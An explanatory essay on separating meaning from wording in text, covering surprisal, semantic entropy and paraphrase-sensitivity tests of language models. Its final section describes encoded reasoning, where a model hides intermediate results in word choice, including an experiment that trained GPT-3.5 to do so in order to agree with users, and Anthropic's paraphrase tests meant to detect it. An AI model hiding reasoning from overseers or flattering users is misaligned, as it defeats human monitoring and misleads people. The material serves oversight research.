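GPT-2 predicted web text better than people did, yet it wrote less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing requires finding only one reasonable continuation, while prediction requires giving a suitable probability to all of them. Much of the prediction score depends on which synonym or rare name comes next.

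Someone who understands a passage perfectly can still predict its words worse than a small model does. For example, an employee who already knows that the office meeting is on Wednesday may have no idea whether the note will call it a "meeting" or a "session". A model that has learned the writer's habits can encode that word in one bit fewer, but this saving reflects no extra information about the day.

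The prediction gap shows that models have learned regularities in text that people can't use, at least in this game. Some of those regularities may bear on a question an overseer cares about, but the score doesn't show which ones.

### Surprisal and reading times

People's reading speed also reveals what they expect, because they slow down at unexpected words. Researchers record how long a reader's eyes rest on each word, or how long the reader waits before pressing a key to reveal the next one. They then check whether a model's surprisal helps predict those times.

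In early studies, models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. From around 2022, with larger models and more training data, the relationship reversed. Very capable models expect words that surprise people. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, show that as models improve at prediction, their fit to reading times first gets better and then gets worse. They find this in two datasets, one of stories and articles and one of newspaper editorials.

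Oh and Linzen attribute the gap between human and model predictions to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model that has memorised Elvis Presley's birthplace gives "Tupelo" a high probability where many readers can't predict the city. Models also have near-perfect access to everything earlier in the text. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, whereas people predict them less accurately and don't speed up as much as they would if they remembered every word.

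Several findings support this account. Proper names are much more predictable to large models than to readers, and the mismatch grows with model size. Training on less data improves the fit to reading data, and in most studies limiting a model's access to earlier words does too. But training on less data changes many things besides memory, and Oh and Linzen call the evidence observational and preliminary. Most of the reading data comes from natural texts, which don't vary the demands on memory in a controlled way.

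Models may also assign too much probability to particular words. Spreading their probabilities more evenly improves the fit to human data. This is consistent with Oh and Linzen's suggestion that people expect a kind of meaning, such as a city name, more than they expect one exact word.

A deeper dispute concerns sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. When readers discover that they have misread the structure of such a sentence, they slow down far more than the surprisal of current models predicts. One explanation is that models can track several possible grammatical structures at once. Another is that prediction accounts for only part of the difficulty, because readers also need time to rebuild the sentence. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that a neural model's surprisal can explain these slowdowns,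 which would mean that the problem lies in the models usually used rather than in surprisal theory.

People's predictions give only a coarse measure of human surprisal. In the cloze task, participants complete a sentence such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", and the share who give a word serves as its probability. With 41 participants, the lowest share above zero is 1/41, or 5.4 bits of surprisal, and any word that nobody gives gets a probability of zero. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) adds that the task collects one considered answer from each person, which may not reflect the quick, graded expectations of normal reading. Model surprisal predicts reading times better than these completions do. Researchers who need a substitute for human surprisal may still have to use a model, but the model that predicts text best is probably the wrong choice.

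### Separating meaning from wording

The bits counted so far cover everything in the text, including its wording. A model's surprisal can differ between two sentences that mean the same thing, so it is an imperfect measure of content. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on a Spanish question about playing chess. An English model might score 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess", so the choice of translation decides which model looks better.

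Dividing the total surprisal into meaning and wording requires the probability of the meaning, which models don't provide. We can calculate it by adding up the probabilities of all the texts that express the meaning. In the office with 32 equally likely notes, the eight phrasings for Wednesday have a total probability of 8/32, which gives 2 bits of surprisal. We can also find the surprisal of the wording once the meaning is known, which is 3 bits, and subtract it from the total of 5 to get the same 2 bits.

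Nobody can list every way of phrasing a clause in a real story, so Sivan and Tsodyks estimate the information in the wording and subtract it from the total. They used 20 spoken accounts of personal experience, many about mortal danger. To get the total for each clause, they ran Llama-3.1-70B on the original story and added up the surprisals of the clause's tokens. GPT-4 then reworded the story clause by clause. They gave Llama the reworded version, with a statement that the two texts told the same narrative in different words, followed by the original. Because the reworded version had already supplied the meaning, Sivan and Tsodyks attributed the remaining surprisal of the original to its wording.

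In the story of the boy in the swimming race, the line about yelling for help had 25.2 bits in total and 14.0 once Llama had the reworded version, which leaves 11.2 bits of meaning. All 1,132 clauses averaged about 40 bits, about 20 of them meaning. Individual clauses ranged from roughly zero to 100 bits of meaning.

The amount of meaning also depends on what the reader already knows. Opening clauses had the most meaning on average, but this difference disappeared when Sivan and Tsodyks gave Llama the interviewer's question that had prompted the story.

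A clause whose meaning a reader can guess in advance should contain few bits of meaning, so such clauses can be used to check the method. ChatGPT guessed 31 of 543 clauses at the first attempt, and people could guess 23 of those 31. Most had values near zero, as expected, but three had between 10 and 12 bits. Some clauses in the stories had negative values, which are impossible for the surprisal of a meaning. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the figure for any one clause.

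The subtraction can give negative values because it measures the pointwise V-information that the reworded story gives Llama about the original clause, and a misleading rewording can make that negative. The result equals the information in the meaning only if the rewording keeps all of the meaning and nothing else. If GPT-4 reworded the office notes but always kept the writer's noun, the noun would count as meaning, and the split would be 3 bits of meaning and 2 of wording. If it replaced "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" with "midweek", and the other two days with "early or late in the week", half of the information about the day would count as wording, and the split would be 1 bit of meaning and 4 of wording.

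### Bits in the structure of a story

In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) estimate the total number of bits in a text from its structure. They had a model divide each of 925 Reddit stories into at most four coherent chunks, divide those chunks in the same way, and continue down to single tokens where it could. The result is a tree for each story, with the whole story at the top.

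They compared these trees with a simple random model, in which every way of placing the dividers is equally likely. A chunk of three tokens with one divider has four possibilities, two of which leave the chunk whole, so the cut has an entropy of 2 bits. The entropy of the tree is the sum of the entropies of all its cuts. With up to four chunks per cut, this entropy is about 3.6 bits per token. Llama-3.3-70B's average surprisal on the same stories was 3.7 bits per token.

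The two figures also rise together across kinds of writing. The best-fitting number of chunks per cut was two for children's stories written by AI, three for those written by people, four for the Reddit fiction and six for modern poetry. Surprisal increased in the same order.

Structure does not make up nearly all the information in a text. If it did, someone who knew only where the chunks begin and end would need just another tenth of a bit per token to recover every word, although the boundaries contain no words. That would also leave no room for the 20 bits of wording that Sivan and Tsodyks, who also co-wrote this study, found in the average clause. The real trees probably have less entropy than the random ones, since the comparison covered the sizes of the chunks but not everything about their arrangement.

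Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out word choice and grammar, and that the entropy is sensitive to how the smallest chunks divide. *Information Theory of Random Composition Trees* (2026), which develops the mathematics, describes the random model as having no semantic or syntactic content. The match is an interesting regularity across collections of text, but it can't show how many bits of a particular message are meaning.

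The trees could in principle help compare readers, because two readers may divide the same story differently. But so far, models have made all the trees in this work.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Adding up the probabilities of different phrasings is more practical for short answers than for stories. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, does this for a model's answers to a question. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups.

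Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question about the capital of France. Eight name Paris, in four phrasings that each occur twice, and two say "Lyon". The five strings are equally common, so their entropy is 2.32 bits. The two meanings have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. The other 1.6 bits come from differences in wording. A researcher who looked only at the strings would think the model was much less certain than it is.

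As Sivan and Tsodyks note, Kuhn and colleagues needed only ten samples per question for semantic entropy to improve their predictions of whether a model's answers were right. Low semantic entropy doesn't guarantee a right answer, since a model that wrongly says "Lyon" every time has zero semantic entropy. The measure also describes the model's uncertainty about what to say, not how much a person or another model would learn from reading the answer.

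### Wording information as an upper limit

Twenty bits of wording per clause is a lot of room. It is enough to pick out one possibility in about a million. For a reader who already knows the meaning, M, the most that the text, T, can add about the answer to any question, Y, is

I(Y;T|M) ≤ H(T|M).

Wording information is therefore an upper limit on what a model could learn from wording that a person ignores, but the model may learn far less. If the writer of an office note tosses a coin to choose between "starts" and "begins", the verb adds 1 bit of wording information but reveals nothing about the writer, the day or anything else. If the writer uses the same two verbs to spell out a random password, the wording information is still 1 bit per note. The measure is the same in both cases because it counts the choices open to the writer, whatever determined them.

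The ceiling applies only to readers who have understood the message. For others, a choice of wording can change what they learn by more bits than the choice itself contains. Suppose a writer tosses a coin to decide whether to name the day of the meeting or give it as a long riddle. The choice contains only 1 bit, but a hurried reader gets 2 bits about the day from the plain version and none from the riddle.

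An estimated upper limit can also be too low if the reworded version reuses the writer's words, because the estimate then leaves out choices that a model could read but a person might ignore. Llama's surprisal tends to overstate the entropy of the wording, but this is harmless in an upper limit.

### When a model judges what means the same

Both methods let a model decide which texts are equivalent. Sivan and Tsodyks use GPT-4 to write the rewordings, and semantic entropy usually relies on a language model to judge whether two answers imply each other. The classes of meaning are supposed to reflect human judgment, so using a model's judgment instead matters a great deal when comparing people with models.

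Small grouping errors can have a large effect on semantic entropy. In the example about France, if the judge wrongly put one of the four phrasings of "Paris" in a group of its own, the shares would become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy would almost double, from 0.72 to 1.37 bits.

Sivan and Tsodyks got similar values when GPT-4 reworded its own rewording and when other models replaced Llama. These checks show that the numbers are stable, but they would not reveal a mistake that the models share, such as GPT-4's treatment of the swimming race as a running race. Because the reworded story leaves out the water, any word in the original that depends on it is harder for Llama to predict, and the method counts some of that lost meaning as wording.

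The judge's errors also matter most where the human and model readings differ. If the judge separates texts that people treat as the same, it counts their difference as meaning, so the wording figure misses the kind of information that a model could use without a person noticing. If the judge merges texts that people would separate, the figure includes differences that a human overseer would have caught.

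A direct test would have people judge whether a sample of the same pairs match in meaning for a stated purpose, then recalculate the bits using their groupings. The human guesses in Sivan and Tsodyks's study test whether people can predict a clause, not whether GPT-4's version means the same to them. Until that test is done, the finding that about half of a clause is wording describes how Llama reads GPT-4's paraphrases, and the share for human readers could be higher or lower.

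## Paraphrase tests on prompts

Wording information sets a limit on what a model could learn from a writer's choice of words. A paraphrase test measures how much that choice changes the model's answers. The researcher rewords a request in several ways that people consider equivalent, sends each version to the model, and checks whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

### Running the test

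A complete test has four steps.

1. Write several versions of each prompt, usually with the help of a language model.
2. Ask people whether the versions mean the same for the purpose at hand, and discard any that don't.
3. Run the model several times on each version, in a new conversation each time.
4. Compare the variation between versions with the variation between repeated runs of one version.

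The last step matters because models normally pick each token at random, weighted by the probabilities they have calculated. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In their tests of models as judges, Subasic and colleagues raised the temperature from near zero to 0.7, an ordinary setting. The kappa for repeated runs of an unchanged prompt fell from 0.89 to 0.39, about as low as rewording had brought it at near-zero temperature. Running each version once at 0.7 would therefore have shown a lot of disagreement even if the wording had no effect.

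*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for models that review scientific papers, changed only the rubric for scoring how constructive a review was. The new scores had a correlation of a little over 0.7 with the old ones, and re-scoring with the original rubric gave about the same correlation. Without that repeat run, the differences would have looked like an effect of the rubric.

### Sensitivity in bits

Take a group of prompts that share one meaning. Let W be the version the model received and A its answer. The mutual information between them is

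I(W;A) = H(A) − Σ p(w) H(A|W = w),

where the sum runs over the versions. H(A) is the uncertainty about the answer when all the versions are mixed together. The sum is the average uncertainty that remains within a single version, which is random variation. The difference between the two is the effect of wording. This quantity equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the answer distributions, a measure of how far each version's answers lie from the mixture of them all.

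Suppose a model reads the office notes and decides whether each one needs a reply. For one note, it answers "yes" with probability 0.9 if the text says the meeting "starts" at ten and 0.6 if it says the meeting "begins" at ten. The two verbs are equally likely, so the overall probability of "yes" is 0.75, which has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The entropy is 0.469 bits for "starts" and 0.971 bits for "begins", an average of 0.720. The divergence is the difference between 0.811 and 0.720, or 0.091 bits. Wording accounts for about 11% of the uncertainty about the answer, and chance accounts for the rest.

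Mutual information is the same in both directions, so 0.091 bits is also what someone could learn about the verb from seeing one answer. With two equally likely versions, the maximum is 1 bit, which occurs when one version always gives "yes" and the other always gives "no". A value of zero means the choice of verb didn't affect the answer to this question, but it could still affect the answer to another.

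The result also depends on which versions the researcher includes. If the model answered "yes" with probability 0.9 for four versions of the note and 0.6 for the fifth, the divergence would fall to 0.065 bits.

Too few runs make the estimate too high, because random differences between samples get counted as information. With ten runs of each of two versions and no true effect, the estimate would average about 0.04 bits. A researcher can check for this by shuffling the version labels among the answers and recalculating. If ten runs of each version gave nine yeses for "starts" and six for "begins", about 30% of shuffles would produce a difference at least that large. With 50 runs of each and the same proportions (45 and 30 yeses), about one shuffle in a thousand would.

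For multiple-choice questions, a researcher can read the model's probability for each option instead of running the prompt repeatedly, if the provider makes those probabilities available. Open-ended questions have no short list of options to read probabilities for. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) notes that estimating divergence between open-ended answers requires either repeated sampling or a restricted set of answers, and that both add cost and error.

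### What other scores miss

Most studies report simpler scores. The table compares three of them with the divergence on the office example, assuming that "yes" is the right answer.

| Score | In the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | 30 points | Gains and losses that cancel out across prompts, and changes from one wrong answer to another |
| Flip rate, from the model's most likely answers | 0% | Changes in confidence |
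| Flip rate, from one random run of each version | 42% | Whether wording or chance caused the flip (two runs of a single version would differ 33% of the time on average) |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.09 bits | The direction of the change |

If a model always gives the same answer to a given version of a prompt, the average divergence between two versions, in bits, equals the flip rate. The two scores differ when answers vary from run to run. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested several scores on simulated data with known effects. Divergence reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost never detected.

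Divergence doesn't show which way a model's answers move. Yang and colleagues changed the gender of the person in real biographies and asked a model whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than it was for a paraphrase. The divergence was also clearly higher, but only by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. They needed a regression to find that changing a man to a woman cut the odds of "professor" by nearly 40%.

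Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so a judge that says "yes" to almost everything can get a low kappa even if its answers rarely change. In the tests by Subasic and colleagues, yes-or-no tasks produced identical judgments more often than graded scales did (32% against 14%) but had a lower kappa (0.21 against 0.28).

The term "mutual information" can also cause confusion, because some studies of medical prompts use it for how much a model's answers to the original prompts reveal about its answers to the changed ones. A high value then means that the answers are stable, the opposite of what it means here. This measure is also zero for a model that gives the same answer to every question, even though that model's answers never change.

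Earlier research often studied the layout of prompts. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied features such as capitalisation and spacing, and reported the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across formats. According to *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), they argued that evaluations should report results for a range of plausible formats. *POSIX* (2024) criticised existing scores for lacking nuance, and proposed one based on how much the probability of a response changes when an equivalent prompt replaces the original.

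### Recent results

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, February 2026) tested 23 models on two kinds of rewording. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote three benchmarks, once by substituting synonyms and once by rearranging sentences, for example from active to passive. Substituting synonyms hurt performance more than rearranging sentences on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with rearranged sentences |
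|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA (clinical cases, scored out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

The models ran at a temperature of zero, so the results contain no information about confidence, but they do give a minimum for the divergence on MMLU. If accuracy fell by 7.72 points, at least 7.72% of answers changed. If repeated runs of each prompt would also have given the same answer, the divergence is at least 0.077 bits per question.

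Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU than smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Kostić and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models are less robust on this task, but a small model may have little accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing among four options would give, and lost 0.9 points. GPT-OSS-120B started at 86.1% and lost 9.7 points. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less.

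*When Protection Overrides Consequences* reports an October 2026 robustness check that found no reliable shift in models' answers when its prompts were paraphrased. The prompts ask whether to deal first with a person or animal in little danger or with an object that is about to be damaged. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 of them. Two other models rejected 23 of the new versions, and the researchers inspected 50 of the rest and found no change in meaning. Four models then answered each new version four times. The share of answers that put the person or animal first changed by 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model, and every confidence interval for the change included zero.

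This is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem. For Jev 1.13, a model built to make structured decisions, the interval ran from −22 to +10 points, so the test could have missed a large effect. The test also compared overall rates, so if rewording made a model more likely to choose the dog in one scene and less likely in another, the two changes would cancel out. Averaging the divergence for each prompt would count both. The researchers caution that their result doesn't show that arbitrary rewording has no effect.

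The amount of rewording also affects the flip rate. Yang and colleagues had a model paraphrase medical cases, changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens, then asked Llama-3.1-8B whether the patient could manage at home. The flip rate rose from 6% with the lightest paraphrases to 14% with the heaviest. Two studies of the same model can therefore get different results because one reworded more of the text.

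Paraphrases are also useful as a baseline for other tests. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone is almost no evidence of gender bias.

For models used as judges, the effect of prompt wording depends heavily on the task. In the October 2026 study by Subasic and colleagues, GPT-oss-120B had a kappa of 0.85 across five wordings when it graded the correctness of answers, but only 0.15 when it judged whether a reply was interesting. Yet wording hardly affected how well a judge's scores correlated with human ratings. On three datasets, the best wording beat the default by at most 0.02. Errors in individual judgments can average out over a dataset, so a judge may be good enough for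 comparing overall scores with people's but unreliable on any one answer.

Averaging the scores from all five wordings raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.54 or 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording. Subasic and colleagues note that some of the gain may come from judging each answer five times rather than from varying the wording.

### People react to wording too

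Psychologists expect two equivalent forms of a test to give the same result, a property they call parallel-forms reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of language models in psychology research, describes models' sensitivity to superficial prompt changes as a failure of parallel-forms reliability. But people's answers aren't perfectly stable either, so a model's sensitivity isn't evidence of a gap until people have answered the same pairs of prompts.

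Guesses about how people would respond can be wrong. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an example. Webson and Pavlick found that models did surprisingly well with irrelevant or misleading instructions, and they assumed that people would not. When they later tested people, the results contradicted this assumption.

Survey researchers have studied how wording affects people's answers for decades. For example, people can answer differently depending on whether a question says "forbidden" or "not allowed", and they tend to favour options near the top of a written list. Tjuatja and colleagues built 2,578 pairs of survey questions to see whether models react as people do. Some pairs differed by one of five changes known to shift people's answers. Others differed by typos or scrambled letters, which earlier research had found to make no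 difference to people. Nine models answered each question 50 times.

No model matched the human pattern on all five kinds of change, and every model shifted significantly in response to some of the typos. People also tend to be less affected by wording when they are confident in their opinions, but in seven of the nine models, certainty was unrelated to the size of the shift. Versions of Llama 2 trained on human feedback reacted less than the base versions to the changes that affect people, and more to the typos.

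These models date from 2023 or earlier. Tjuatja and colleagues took their human results from earlier research instead of testing their own pairs on people, so they can compare the direction of the shifts but not their size. Some changes also go beyond wording, such as removing the middle option from a scale.

Subasic and colleagues gave people and models the same rewordings, and people agreed more than models did. Because at least three annotators rated each example, the human score may partly measure agreement between people rather than each person's consistency. They also cite an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines for human annotators lowered their kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. Wording therefore affects people's judgments too, but less than it affected the models that Subasic and colleagues tested.

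The MedPerturb Dataset (2025) compares models with clinical experts and reports that changes to a patient's gender or style of writing affected the models' treatment decisions more than the experts'. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with models only and added paraphrases of matching length as a baseline. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect beyond that of the paraphrases. The experts' decisions may still be more stable than the models', but most of the changes in the models' decisions seem to reflect a sensitivity to editing in general.

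Human sensitivity to a paraphrase is also hard to measure in bits because people remember their answers. Researchers therefore often give each version to a different group and compare the groups, which can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose half of all people would switch from "yes" to "no" when "starts" becomes "begins", and the other half would switch from "no" to "yes". Each person has a divergence of 1 bit, but both groups say "yes" half the time, so the measured divergence is zero. The divergence between groups is never larger than the average person's divergence, and it may be much smaller. Comparing the group figure with repeated runs of one model can therefore exaggerate the model's relative sensitivity.

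### When models react less than people

A model can also miss a difference that people notice. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this by altering a few words, sometimes only a letter, to change the meaning of 30 descriptions of behaviour. In one description, a person cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". Each of the 374 participants saw either the original or the edited descriptions and rated how ethical the behaviour was, from −4 to +4.

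| Reader | Average shift in rating |
|---|---|
| People | 2.20 |
| CENTAUR (a model trained on data from psychology experiments) | 1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 |

After the edit, the average human rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. People disapproved of closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour but not on an elderly mosquito, but GPT-4o-mini rated both below −3. The edits to these items carried information that affected people's answers but hardly affected the model's.

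A small shift can have causes other than a failure to read. GPT-4o-mini disapproved of setting traps for rats as well as for stray cats, which could be a moral view rather than an oversight. The prompts also included example ratings, which could have influenced the models. All four models are now old, so the study shows that models can react too little to a change of wording, but it does not show that current models do.

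GPT-4o-mini would score well on paraphrase tests of these scenarios because its answers barely change. Low sensitivity is good only if the model's answers still change when the meaning does, so a researcher should include some edits that ought to change the answer. Yang and colleagues did this by swapping the patient's gender and asking "Is this patient male?" The two models they tested changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time.

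### Other explanations for changed answers

Some paraphrases change the meaning. In one MMLU question that Kostić and colleagues use as an illustration, the synonym version changed the right answer from "Hierarchy of needs", Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student might also do worse without the theories' names. To preserve meaning, Kostić and colleagues relied on instructions to the rewriting model, such as keeping technical terms, rather than on human judges. Their figure of 7.72 points therefore combines sensitivity to wording with the loss of information in the names.

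Even a few faulty paraphrases can inflate the flip rate. If one in ten changed the right answer, a perfect reader would have a flip rate of 10%, not far below the 14.1% that Yang and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-R1. They acknowledge that no rewording of a medical case is sure to preserve its meaning.

Subasic and colleagues have some evidence that changes of meaning don't explain their results. If such changes did, judges should agree more on pairs of prompts that are closer in meaning, but an automatic measure of similarity had almost no correlation with agreement (−0.11). However, nearly all the prompts scored between 0.92 and 0.95 for similarity, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range. Human ratings of each pair would be a better test, since the annotators gave an average rating of 76 out of 100, which suggests that they had reservations about some pairs.

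Exact-match scoring can also make a model seem more sensitive to paraphrase than it is, because it counts "three" and "3" as different answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared exact-match scoring with scoring by a language model on six datasets and found much less sensitivity with the language model. It concludes that most of the sensitivity in earlier work came from the scoring. Grouping answers by meaning avoids the problem, but a model that scores answers can be sensitive to its instructions, so the researcher should keep those fixed and check a sample of its scores by hand.

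This objection is weaker for tests with fixed answer options, such as MMLU, although format can interfere there too. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reworded school science questions and kept the answer options unchanged. Two models with about 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy. Some errors seemed to come from the strict output format.

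Memorisation could explain part of such a loss. Benchmark questions circulate online, and a model may have trained on them together with their answers. The original wording would then help the model recall the answer, and a paraphrase would remove that cue. Navarro Carranza raises this possibility but did not check whether the models had trained on the questions. Faulty paraphrases may also have contributed. The automatic checks tested the length of each paraphrase and whether the text had changed, but not whether it kept the same meaning, and manual inspection found paraphrases that added or dropped information.

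If memorisation is the cause, the original wording gives the model usable information that most people lack, so the reading gap is real. But the gap applies only to familiar text and is little evidence of how the model would read a new message. Researchers can test whether memorisation is the cause by comparing new paraphrases only with each other. A difference caused only by memorising the original should then disappear.

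Questions that compare two things avoid most of these problems. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and then swapped the names. The swap doesn't change the question's meaning, and the answer is always one of the two names. Most of the pairs are also unlikely to appear together in training data, because the researchers chose them at random from long lists.

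The order of the names still affected every model's answers, and in most small and medium-sized models it had more effect than knowledge of the relevant numbers. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct name was in the position the model chose more often. If a model with this bias is right half the time overall, its accuracy is about 67% with one order and 33% with the other, which amounts to 0.08 bits. Knowledge of the numbers had more influence in larger models, and all the models used it more consistently when they wrote out their reasoning first.

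Lehmann and colleagues tested only models. People also tend to favour options near the top of a written list, so human readers may share part of this effect.

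## Paraphrase tests on a model's own reasoning

The tests so far mostly reworded text given to a model, but a model also reads its own writing. It produces its chain of thought one token at a time and computes each new token from all the earlier ones, so every line of reasoning becomes input for the next. It matters to an overseer who reads this text whether the reasoning helps the model only through the meaning a person would take from it, or also through its exact wording.

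Researchers call the second possibility encoded reasoning. The model would store an intermediate result in its choice between phrasings that people treat as equivalent, then use that result later. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) argue in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* that ordinary training could favour this, because developers reward right answers but may penalise reasoning that is long or that annotators dislike.

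In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues found that models of the time were not sensitive to the exact phrasing of their reasoning on mathematics and logic problems. Roger and Greenblatt concluded that those models were unlikely to be using encoded reasoning on such problems, but showed that a model can learn to use it. They trained GPT-3.5 to encode an intermediate result in its wording. The model needed that result to work out which political answer a user would agree with. It agreed with the user 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a version that answered directly. A version with randomly chosen wording did no better than the direct one, so the gain came from the information in the wording.

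### Retraining on paraphrases

In 2025 Roger, by then at Anthropic, used a four-step test to check whether a reasoning model had picked up such a habit without being taught.

1. Collect 10,000 texts in which an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a version saved before training finished) reasoned its way to the right answer on a mathematics problem.
2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase each text.
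3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which has only learned to predict text, to reason in the style of the originals. Train another copy on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies' accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

If the original wording held something useful, the copy that learned from paraphrases should do worse. The difference was only about 1.4 percentage points, whereas removing the reasoning altogether lowered performance by more than 50.

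Roger did not assume that the paraphrases had removed everything the wording might carry. After looking at them, he judged that they had removed at least a fifth. If accuracy falls in proportion to the share removed, then

contribution of wording ≤ accuracy gap / share removed = 1.4 / 0.2 = 7 points.

The one-fifth figure is a judgment, and the bound depends heavily on it. If the paraphraser had removed only 3% of the signal, the same gap would allow the wording to contribute 47 points, nearly the whole benefit of reasoning. The bound also assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the signal removed, but a model might lose nothing if the remaining signal repeats the missing fifth. Roger also notes that a small part of the visible reasoning may produce most of the gain in accuracy. If so, a model could do much of its reasoning in the wording with little effect on the score.

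Sampling error also loosens the bound. Each accuracy comes from 1,500 answers, so if the true accuracies were around 80%, chance could move the gap by up to about 3 points in either direction. A true gap of 4.3 points would raise the bound from 7 to about 21. Roger wrote that he would be very worried by a gap of around 5 points on some future model. By his rule, the wording could then contribute up to 25 points, about half the benefit of reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the model doing most of its mathematics through its choice of words, but weaker evidence against it doing a little that way.

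Roger also ran several variations:

- Paraphrasing each text in separate chunks, which made the style less uniform, gave slightly lower accuracy. For the main comparison he had dropped the texts whose length changed by more than a quarter, about one in ten. He did not do so here, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.
- Smaller base models were much less accurate overall, but it made little difference to them whether they learned from originals or paraphrases.
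- Deleting 5% of the words at random slightly reduced one smaller model's accuracy, and deleting 20% reduced it a lot. A fragile signal in the original wording should have made the originals suffer more than the paraphrases, but there was no significant difference.
- A model that counted from 1 to 3,000 before answering did poorly, as did one with no reasoning at all. The benefit of reasoning therefore doesn't come merely from having more tokens to compute with.

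### Paraphrasing while the model reasons

A more direct test would have another model reword each paragraph of the reasoning as soon as the first model writes it, with the first model continuing from the reworded version. If the first model still reaches the right answer as often as it does without the rewording, it must be relying on the meaning of the reasoning rather than its original wording.

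Roger tried this in exploratory runs and found that asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, cut its accuracy on MATH by 7%. The reworded paragraphs also look unlike the model's usual reasoning, which could disrupt its performance even if the original wording contained no encoded reasoning. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from the blocks, the unfamiliar style or the loss of encoded reasoning.

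Comparing paraphrased blocks with unparaphrased ones would remove the first of these explanations. Training the model beforehand to reason while a paraphraser interrupts it should reduce the second, but the model might then learn to use whatever signals survive paraphrasing. Retraining a base model avoids the interruptions, because each copy learns one style and reasons in it throughout. The paraphrased style could still be harder to learn, which Roger tried to limit by asking for very common formatting.

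### Results on later models

Anthropic has since used the retraining test in its safety evaluations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, describes a run with 11,000 mathematics texts. The paraphraser was now based on Claude Sonnet 4 and had new instructions, which made it copy large chunks of the original less often than Roger's had. The earlier copying is a reason for caution about how much Roger's paraphraser removed. The two retrained copies performed very similarly on AIME 2025, a competition for strong school students.

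Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with the same paraphraser and an internal mathematics benchmark, and again found very similar performance. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of that evaluation, gives approximate values from its chart, with both copies right about 86% of the time and a model with no reasoning text right about 16% of the time.

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Texts | Mathematics test | Originals compared with paraphrases |
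|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early checkpoint | 10,000 | MATH | About 1.4 points apart |
| Claude Opus 4.6, before the final version | 11,000 | AIME 2025 | "Very similar" |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 9,000 | Internal benchmark | Both about 86% |

The Mythos Preview scores differ by 0.2 points at most. Under Roger's one-fifth assumption, and ignoring sampling error, the wording could contribute 1 point of the 70 that reasoning adds. The Opus 4.6 result is less precise than the number of texts suggests. The two 2025 AIME papers have 30 questions in total, and each copy answered every question 16 times, for a total of 480 answers. At 80% accuracy, chance could move the gap by up to 5 points, so the test could miss a gap as large as Roger said would worry him.

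Both tests used reasoning from model versions Anthropic saved before training ended, because the procedure takes a lot of resources. Anthropic expects that encoded reasoning would emerge gradually, and notes that most of the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) had happened by then.

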